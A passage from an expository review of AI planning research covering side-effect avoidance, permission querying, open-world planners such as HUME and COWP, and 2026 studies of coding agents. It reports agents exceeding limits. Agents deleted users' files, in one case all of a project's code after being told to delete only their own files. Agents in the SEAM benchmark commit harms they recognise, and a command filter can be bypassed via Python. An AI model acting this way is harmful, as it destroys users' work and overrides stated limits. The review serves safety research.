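The planner can also ask the user for permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that knows how its actions change the world but not which changes the user will accept. The agent divides features of the environment into free features, which it may change, locked features, which it may not, and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user gives permission.

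This rule resembles the closed-world assumption applied to permissions, because a missing permission counts as no permission. Unlike the assumption that a door not listed as locked is unlocked, it makes fewer plans acceptable. It can protect a carpet only if the model includes the carpet and correctly predicts when the robot will dirty it.

Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door and either moving one of two boxes or walking around them. There are also a third box and two other doors, but no best route would ever change these, whatever the user allowed. The robot finds the relevant features as follows:

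1. It plans as if it could change every unknown feature and finds the route over the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new route moves the first box and opens the door, so both of these are relevant.
3. It tries further combinations of locked features until no new ones appear. This adds the second box.

The robot therefore needs to ask about at most four of the seven unknown features. If it can ask about only a few, it chooses the question that minimises its worst-case regret, which is how much worse its plan could be than the one a better question would have allowed. The method assumes that the robot already has one acceptable route. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops this assumption and describes how to minimise the average number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none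 exists.

Asking works well when the user understands the consequences. A softbot that asks "May I delete paper.tex?" leaves the decision to a user who may know there is no backup, even if the softbot's model doesn't cover backups.

### Is avoiding side effects the frame problem?

In research on learning agents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) states in a footnote that side effects "intuitively" seem related to the frame problem. Its example of a side effect is a robot knocking over a vase while moving a box for a reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also calls the problems related. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) goes further and describes side-effect avoidance as "a version of" the frame problem, because an action can have many effects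 and a designer cannot practically penalise every bad one.

The planning researchers did not make this connection. Weld and Etzioni mentioned the ramification problem but not the frame problem, and Zhang and colleagues mentioned neither. Klassen and colleagues used the term "frame assumption" for the rule that other facts persist after an action, not for the difficulty of specifying harmless goals.

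I think the frame problem and side-effect avoidance are similar only to a limited extent. Both involve lists too long for anyone to write, but the frame problem concerns what does stay the same, while side-effect avoidance concerns what should. A planner with Reiter's successor state axioms could correctly predict that its robot will break the vase, but that prediction alone would not make it choose another route. A constraint protecting the vase would be useless if the model did not predict the collision.

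Turner and colleagues penalise actions that change how well the agent could pursue some other, randomly generated objective, so they don't have to list the bad effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method. It replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that the system adjusts as it operates, and provides guarantees on how often the system violates the limit.

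Amodei and colleagues pointed out that penalising every change may also lead an agent to resist natural events and other people's actions, because it tries to keep the world as it was. Klassen and colleagues noted that this problem is less obvious in classical planning, whose models usually exclude both. On a shared computer, however, a softbot that tried to keep every file unchanged might undo another user's work.

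### Deleted files in 2026

Software agents now delete real files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 290 public reports about coding agents, which use a language model to write code and run commands, and examines the impact of 207 confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks. Deletion accounted for 39 per cent of the harmful operations. Of the cases where the researchers knew whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent involved permanent loss, including the loss of personal files without backups. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so the figures do not show how often agents lose files.

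Some of these failures resemble the first version of the disk example. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell interpreted the name as the user's home directory and deleted that instead. The agent predicted the command's effect incorrectly, so checking that prediction against a constraint would not have helped.

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, tests something closer to the second version. The user gives a harmless instruction, and the agent must combine two harmless facts to recognise a hazard, such as an allergy or a medication interaction. According to its full title, agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway".

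In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, stating a limit was sometimes not enough either. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Weld and Etzioni's planner checks a constraint before adding each action to the plan, whereas a language model may read an instruction and fail to follow it. Filters that block particular commands are also unreliable, because an agent that cannot use "rm" can delete the same file with a line of Python. The 1994 constraint avoids this weakness because it applies to the loss of a file, whichever command causes it.

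Recent systems revive parts of the 1994 approach. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) has a language model replace an unsafe request with a safe goal. If the direct route would break a safety rule, the language model must look for another, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner evades a threat or rejects an action. The language model must also drop any outcome the robot's skills cannot achieve in the "known world", so its choices still depend on what the model of the world contains.

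*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each software tool by whether it computes, reads, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. The agent must propose any irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it. Sending an e-mail counts as irreversible because the recipient may read it, even though the sender's mailbox only gains a message. Training helped small language models follow the rule with familiar tools, but the improvement carried over only partly to new ones. The labels also have to be right, just as the softbot's planner needed an accurate description of "rm".

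Zhong and colleagues built the protection into a file system, YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the agent's goal, but the user could still reject them. If a softbot ran "rm paper.tex" on this file system, the original would survive until the user approved the deletion, whether or not the softbot's model included backups. Keeping the original cannot undo a password leak, so YoloFS can also block access to sensitive files or ask the user before an agent reads them.

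## Robots that meet objects and situations missing from their models

The softbot could learn the contents of a directory with one command because UNIX keeps a list of the files. A search-and-rescue robot has no such list of the injured people in a damaged building, so it has to go and find them. Until it finds someone, its planner can't include that person in a plan, because the person isn't in its model.

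Shakey's model left out objects too, but Shakey could treat an unexpected box as an obstacle and add it after a collision. For a search robot, the missing objects are the reason for the trip. Suppose its goal is to report every injured person:

$$\forall x\,\big[Person(x) \land Injured(x) \rightarrow Reported(x)\big]$$

If a classical planner's model names no people, the planner treats the goal "every injured person has been reported" as already achieved, because there is nobody in the model left to report. For the same reason, it treats the goal "some injured person has been reported" as impossible to achieve.

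### Reporting people nobody has listed

Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010), in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds*, dealt with this by adding a new kind of goal. An open-world quantified goal specifies what the robot should do about objects of a certain type if it finds any. The instruction "report any injured person you find" has five parts:

| Part of the goal | In this example |
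|---|---|
| Where to look | Every zone of the building |
| What to look for | A human |
| When a zone counts as searched | The robot has looked for a human there |
| What a find would establish | The human is injured and is in that zone |
| What to do about it | Report the human, for a reward of 100 |

The report is a soft goal, so the planner may leave it unachieved. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward minus the total cost of its actions.

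Suppose a robot must carry medical supplies to the end of a corridor with two rooms off it. Visiting room 1 adds 30 to the cost, and visiting room 2, which is full of rubble, adds 120. The planner and the robot proceed as follows:

1. The planner invents a person for each room and adds to its model that this person is there and is injured.
2. It compares rewards and costs. Reporting the invented person in room 1 gains 100 − 30 = 70, while reporting the one in room 2 loses 20. The plan therefore includes room 1 and skips room 2.
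3. The robot looks around room 1. The room now counts as searched, so the planner deletes the invented person and everything it assumed about them.
4. If the robot saw a real injured person, the planner adds that person and the goal of reporting them. If it saw nobody, the robot continues down the corridor.

After step 3, the planner treats the people the robot has seen in room 1 as the only ones there, much as the softbot did with files after a listing. Between observations, it runs an ordinary closed-world search over a model that contains some imaginary people. Talamadupula's group openly called the planner closed-world in the title of another 2010 paper, *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*.

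Whoever writes the goal still has to know what types of things might turn up. The robot can report a human nobody has listed, but it has no instruction for a trapped dog. It will also miss any injured person in room 2 because someone set the reward at 100 instead of 150.

Assuming that every unsearched room contains a person is optimistic, since most rooms may be empty. In hindsight optimisation, a more cautious method, the robot samples several complete worlds that fit what it knows, makes a plan in each, and takes the action that does best on average. Suppose visiting room 1 earns 100 points if an injured person is there, and every visit deducts 30. If the room contains an injured person in two out of ten samples, the average result is 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so the robot skips it. The method needs a reasonable source of samples, and the planner still treats each sampled world as completely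 known.

### Objects that a plan creates

The people in the building exist before the robot finds them, but some actions create new objects. Cutting a pizza, for example, makes slices that did not exist when planning began. A classical planner can handle this only if someone names every possible slice in advance. Soutchanski and Liu (2025) dropped domain closure to allow for such problems in *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains*, and Soutchanski (2026) reported further tests in *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models*.

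In the pizza example, tray T1 holds a slice that runs from 0 to 100 degrees, and the goal is for two people to get slices of equal size. The problem does not specify how many people, trays or slices there are. Cutting a slice in half destroys it and creates two new ones. The planner can cut the slice on T1 at 50 degrees and serve one half to Bob and the other to Sue. This plan works no matter how many other trays exist, because every step depends only on facts available to the planner.

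Without the fact about T1, there is no plan, even if the kitchen contains pizza, because each action has to be possible in every world that fits the known facts, and some of those worlds contain no pizza. A person would go and look, but the planner can't, because Soutchanski left out sensing actions for simplicity. He notes in *Proper Open World Planning*, a shorter paper, that they could be included. The planner can therefore handle objects that its own actions create but, unlike a search robot, it cannot discover existing objects that are missing from its model.

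It also drops the closed-world assumption about facts. In another of Soutchanski's examples, truck T2 contains box B2 and possibly other boxes, and only B4 and B5 could be in truck T3. The goal is to have B2 where T2 is parked, so unloading B2 is enough. A closed-world planner would find the same plan, but it would also conclude that T3 is empty.

The program keeps two lists for each fluent $F$. List $T$ contains the cases in which $F$ is known to be true, and list $N$ contains those in which it is known to be false. Anything on neither list is unknown. If an action makes $F$ true in the cases $\gamma^{+}$ and false in the cases $\gamma^{-}$, the new lists are

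$$T' = (T \setminus \gamma^{-}) \cup \gamma^{+} \qquad\qquad N' = (N \setminus \gamma^{+}) \cup \gamma^{-}$$

The first formula has the same form as the STRIPS rule for updating a model. The second is necessary because the program cannot assume that a fact is false just because its entry is missing. The program still relies on the STRIPS assumption, because it leaves every other entry unchanged.

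With unlimited objects, the search could be infinite. Three restrictions prevent this. Preconditions may require only facts that are known to be true and simple comparisons, such as one angle being greater than another, so only finitely many actions are possible at each step. Unnamed objects are interchangeable, so one made-up name can stand for all of them in a simple query. Finally, the user sets a maximum plan length. Soutchanski and Liu proved that within this limit the method is sound and complete, meaning that any plan it returns works in every world that fits the known facts, and that it finds such a plan if there is one.

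The search works on sequences of actions. The program takes the most promising sequence $\sigma$ from a queue, recomputes the facts from the start, and checks the goal. If the goal is not yet true, the program adds every possible next action and puts the longer sequences back in the queue. It ranks them by

$$f(\sigma) = g(\sigma) + h(\sigma)$$

where $g$ is the number of actions so far and $h$ estimates how many remain. To get the estimate, the program solves an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. Searching by $f$ is called A* search, and searching by $h$ alone is called greedy search.

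Both papers tested the method on a version of the number game from the British television programme *Countdown*. Each counter holds a number. An action adds or multiplies the numbers in two counters, stores the result in one counter and uses up the other. The goal is to produce a target number.

| Test | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, up to 3 counters | A* | Two-step plans in under a second |
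| 2025, 4 counters | A* | Three-step plans within 5 minutes |
| 2025, more than 4 counters | A* | No plan within 10 minutes |
| 2026, at least 6 counters, addition | Greedy | 9 of 10 solved, in 9 to 425 seconds |
| 2026, at least 6 counters, addition | A* | 10 of 10 solved, in 11 to 90 seconds |
| 2026, at least 6 counters, multiplication | Greedy | 10 of 10 solved, in 9 to 15 seconds |
| 2026, at least 6 counters, multiplication | A* | 10 of 10 solved, in 12 to 40 seconds |

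Greedy search ran out of memory on the addition problem it failed to solve, while A* took about a minute. On another problem, greedy search examined 10,147 sequences and A* examined five. The 2026 program also keeps a second queue of sequences that its estimate marks as useful, and takes half its candidates from there. This may explain much of the improvement over 2025, but it's hard to tell because the two papers used different problems.

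A child with a pencil could solve many of these small puzzles, but they become difficult because the number of objects grows. Combining one of $C$ counters once with each of the others can give it $2(C-1)$ new values, and each of these can go into further sums. Neither paper tests a robot, and Soutchanski claims only that the planner "can sometimes solve" such problems and thinks it needs better estimates to handle others efficiently.

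### Asking a language model what is missing

People write both Talamadupula's goal, which specifies the missing things a robot should expect, and Soutchanski's axioms, which specify the objects an action can create. Around 2022, researchers began to get some of this knowledge from large language models, which have learned a great deal of common sense about kitchens and cups from text.

*Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds*, by Ding and colleagues (2022), presents COWP (Common sense-based Open-World Planning), an early system that combines a classical planner with GPT-3. A later paper, *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023), gives the example of a robot that cannot grasp the cup it is supposed to deliver, or serve water in the usual ways, because of the cup's condition. COWP queries the language model for knowledge to add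 to the planner's operators as new preconditions and effects. If the cup were cracked, for example, the useful additions might be that a cup must be whole to hold water and that a bowl could hold it instead. The classical planner then searches again with the expanded operators.

Ding and colleagues collected 561 situations that could interrupt a robot's work in a dining setting. They reported that COWP did better on these than both closed-world planners and earlier open-world planners. They also demonstrated it on a delivery robot with an arm.

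However, a language model's general knowledge can be wrong about a particular kitchen. It suggests that drinks are in the refrigerator, but this household may keep them on the counter. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* that most systems of this kind assume the added knowledge is correct or revise it only after an action has failed. Some errors never cause an action to fail. For example, a robot that picks up the wrong remote control can still put it away in the cabinet and report success.

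### Guesses that the robot has to check

Xiao and colleagues' system, HUME, treats everything the language model adds as a hypothesis that an object is in a certain place, that an object has a certain attribute, or that an action has a certain effect. Each hypothesis comes with the facts to add to the planner's PDDL model, any other hypothesis it depends on, and the conditions under which the robot could check it. For example, the robot can check whether there is a plate in the refrigerator only when it is standing at the open refrigerator. It can check whether the plate is orange only if the plate exists and the robot is holding it.

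In one test in a real home, the robot had to deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table. There were three similar cans, one each in the refrigerator, on the coffee table and on the kitchen island, and only the one on the island was sugar-free. The robot's model included the furniture but not the drinks.

1. A language model translates the instruction into a logical goal, that some object is a drink, is zero-sugar and is at the table.
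2. The system compares this goal with the robot's model and finds that it has no drink and no information about sugar. The language model guesses that there is a drink in the refrigerator and that it is zero-sugar.
3. A classical planner, Fast Downward, makes a plan that includes the checks: go to the refrigerator, open it, check that there is a drink, pick it up, check that it is zero-sugar, and take it to the table.
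4. The robot finds a can and picks it up. It photographs the can from four sides, turning its wrist by 90 degrees each time. A second model, which answers questions about images, decides that this is an ordinary drink.
5. The system records that the guess was wrong so that the language model won't repeat it. The next guess is the kitchen island. The robot goes there, puts the first can down, picks up the other one, confirms that it is zero-sugar and delivers it.

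When the system plans the checks, it assumes that they will succeed, because a failed check can't contribute to the current plan. If a check fails, the system makes new guesses. Talamadupula's planner similarly assumed that it would find people in unsearched rooms.

To make the planner favor early checks, Xiao and colleagues also gave each action two versions. An action carries a penalty of 1 if it involves an object with no unchecked guesses and 10 if it involves an object with unchecked guesses. The robot has to pick up the can before it can read the label, so picking it up adds 10 to the plan's total penalty. If the robot then checks the label immediately, putting the can down at the table adds only 1.

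A system can guess an action's effects in the same way. In a separate demonstration, a humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds without knowing what the "increase" button did. The system guessed that each press added 10 seconds, pressed the button, saw that the time had gone up by 5 seconds, and replanned with the corrected value.

### How the planners compared

Xiao and colleagues compared six planners, three that used a classical planner and three that used a language model to write the plan directly. In each group, one version had only the original model, one treated the guesses as facts, and one treated them as uncertain and checked them. All six used GPT-4.1 where they needed a language model.

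The first test was a variant of the blocks world with three to eight blocks and three to eight machines that could heat, freeze or wash a block. Half the machines had no label, so the robot had to try them out. The second test used simulated homes with an average of 52 objects and 34 locations. Each planner attempted eight tasks, such as putting a metal kettle in a refrigerator, three times in each of five homes, for a total of 120 attempts. The third test used the real home, with five tasks and three attempts at each.

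In the blocks test, the planners that had only the original model consistently failed. Adding guesses substantially improved how often both groups succeeded and how direct their routes were, and checking the guesses improved both measures again. The planners ranked similarly in the simulated homes, although the language-model planner gained less there. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the larger number of objects and places made it harder for the language model to follow the rules about when a check is possible. Checking also clearly improved results in the real home, but each planner made only 15 attempts there, so a single attempt changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points.

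The real-home results also measure only the planning, so they don't show how well the robot would work in a household without the researchers' help. When the robot failed to carry out a feasible action, the researchers had it try again until it succeeded, and if it dropped something, they put the object where it should have been.

Planners that didn't check objects took the first remote control they found, though it lacked the red button mentioned in the instructions, and heated a fish burger when the order was for chicken. Planners that relied on a language model to write the plan often got stuck, for example by picking something up and then needing a free hand to open the cabinet. The classical planner opened the cabinet first because its operator for opening a door requires an empty hand. HUME still failed when a check gave the wrong answer. The robot's grip on an object could hide the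 button or label it needed to see, so it sometimes accepted a fish burger as chicken.

HUME's loop took 7.6 seconds to produce and update guesses and 0.25 seconds to plan, compared with 7.0 seconds for a language model to write a plan directly. In long blocks-world tasks, HUME needed about 38.5 per cent fewer replans. If every replan takes one loop, it spent roughly 30 per cent less time planning. On a real robot this saving is minor, because planning took only 7.6 per cent of the time and movement took most of the rest.

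The robot checks a guess about an action by performing the action. In one task, it had to turn off the living-room light at a panel with two switches. It pressed the first, went to the living room, found the light still on, and went back and pressed the second. The first switch controlled the kitchen and meeting-room lights, so the robot presumably changed those, and the account of the run doesn't mention it switching them back. In another task, it opened the refrigerator, fetched a mug and put it inside. The account ends there, apparently with the door open. The goal didn't include the other lights or the door. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint would have covered both, provided that the model recorded their initial states.

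### What these planners still hold fixed

Each of these systems opens part of the model and keeps the rest closed:

| System | What may be missing from the model | What a person fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world quantified goals | Objects of a named type | Types, actions, effects and rewards |
| Soutchanski's planner | Objects and initial facts | Actions, effects, maximum plan length |
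| COWP | Preconditions and effects | What the robot can physically do |
| HUME | Objects, attributes and some effects | Skills, form of the goal, sensing |

HUME is the most open of the four, and Xiao and colleagues list its assumptions. The robot in the home had six skills: driving, picking up, putting down, opening, closing, and triggering a switch or appliance. The system can learn that a switch controls the living-room light, but it cannot invent a way to unscrew the bulb. Xiao and colleagues also assume that each skill works reliably once the robot can see what it needs to.

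The fixed list of skills limits the robot's commands but not their consequences. For example, the effects of "trigger" depend on what the switch is connected to, which the designers don't have to know.

The goal must be expressible in logic and mention every missing concept. HUME looks for a zero-sugar drink because the instruction includes the word "zero-sugar". If a diabetic person asks for a drink without mentioning their diabetes, HUME finds no missing concept, because the goal contains nothing about sugar. Xiao and colleagues want future versions to find missing concepts by examining failures, but giving sugar to a diabetic would not register as a failed action.

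Sensing also has to be reliable, because the system adds a hypothesis to its model as a fact once the robot has confirmed it. The object detector works from a finite list of object types, and if a fish burger passes the check for a chicken burger, the system treats it as a chicken burger from then on. If the language model supplies no condition for checking a hypothesis, the system assumes that the hypothesis is true. This default is much like Reiter's, except that the language model's output determines where it applies.

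Xiao and colleagues also assume that every task is possible. They didn't let the language model declare a task impossible, because it might give up too early. If the house has no zero-sugar drink, the robot keeps guessing and searching until it reaches a limit on attempts. The softbot with local closed-world information could have stopped once it had complete records of the places it needed to search.

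Optimism is also dangerous when a step is irreversible. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes through an unknown door to see what is behind it and then can't open the door from the other side. HUME represents a guess only as true, false or unknown, so it cannot weigh a small chance of getting trapped against the value of looking. They chose this representation because language models do not yet give reliable probabilities for what they generate.

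### The case for keeping a closed world

Closed-world planning is still widely used for good reasons, the most familiar being speed. Most of that speed comes from having complete facts. Soutchanski cites Röger, Helmert and Nebel (2008), who showed that dropping domain closure alone makes no difference to the planning problem as long as the initial facts are complete. All the unnamed objects are then identical, so a few extra names can represent them. But if the planner lacks complete knowledge of even one property, such as which boxes are fragile, planning becomes significantly more complex. A designer who wants a fast planner can therefore allow unlimited objects more easily than objects with unknown properties.

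Even HUME closes its world for the length of each plan. Xiao and colleagues explain why with a rough calculation. Let $m$ be the number of unknown facts, $k$ the number of values each could have, $b$ the number of actions available at each step and $d$ the number of steps. The cost of planning directly under uncertainty grows as

$$(b \cdot k^{m})^{d}$$

while choosing one set of guesses at a time and planning as if it were true grows as

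$$k^{m} \cdot b^{d}$$

With two unknown facts, three possible values for each, four actions and five steps, the first expression is about 60 million and the second is 9,216. These are worst cases, and the faster method has the drawback of not preparing for wrong guesses. But the gap is so large that a household robot would be hard to build without some temporary closure.

Another reason to assume a closed world is that a planner that searches every possibility can then prove that a goal is unreachable, which is useful to know before a robot spends an hour driving around. Soutchanski and Liu's planner can show only that no plan up to the maximum length is certain to work. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that proving a task impossible in an open world is generally intractable.

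With a closed model, people can also check a plan step by step by comparing each precondition with the facts, and Lifschitz's conditions state what an operator has to get right. In the pizza example, Soutchanski defines the size of a slice as the difference between its two angles, but the printed axiom adds them. Under that axiom, Bob's slice has size 50 and Sue's has size 150, so the plan would not achieve equal slices. This is surely a misprint, and a reader can find it with simple arithmetic. It would be much harder to find the equivalent mistake inside a language model that had concluded that a bowl was clean.

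These advantages depend on the model being correct. The 2023 paper on COWP describes planners with hand-written knowledge as fragile when unforeseen situations are common. Scanning every box on arrival can prevent many such situations in a warehouse, but people at home move things like mugs without recording the change.

The comparison of the six planners suggests that language models and classical planners are suited to different parts of the problem. As the tasks became more open, whether the system checked its guesses mattered more than whether it used a classical planner or a language model. The classical planner's strict preconditions mattered more on longer and more constrained tasks. HUME uses the language model to propose what might be missing and a closed-world planner to work out what would follow.

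### Agents with no list of objects

Many language-model agents that work in software have no such planner. HUME's robot starts with a map, a vocabulary and six skills with prewritten operators, while a coding agent may start with an instruction and a command line. In PDDL terms, the coding agent has a single operator, "run this command", whose argument can be almost any text. Nobody has listed the files, servers and accounts that a command might affect, or described what each command adds and deletes.

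There is then no domain to close. A designer can write in the instructions that the project folder is all there is, but this only describes the computer, and it may be false. Suppose the computer is also connected to a shared drive that the agent's account can change. The instructions don't disconnect the drive, and if the agent lists the available drives, it will find it, just as the robot found the second can.

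What the agent can affect depends on its tools, its account's permissions and the machine's network connections. If the account can only read the shared drive, a command to delete a file there fails whether or not the agent knows that the drive exists. A file system like YoloFS, which holds changes back until the user approves them, also works regardless of what the agent knows about the drive. These limits apply when a command runs, so nobody has to predict which commands the agent will think of.

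They do require someone to know what the account can reach. An administrator who has forgotten about the shared drive may leave it open to changes, and a supposedly isolated test environment may have a working internet connection. It is safer to deny access to everything and then permit particular folders and services. The administrator then has to list only what the agent needs, and the agent cannot reach a forgotten drive.
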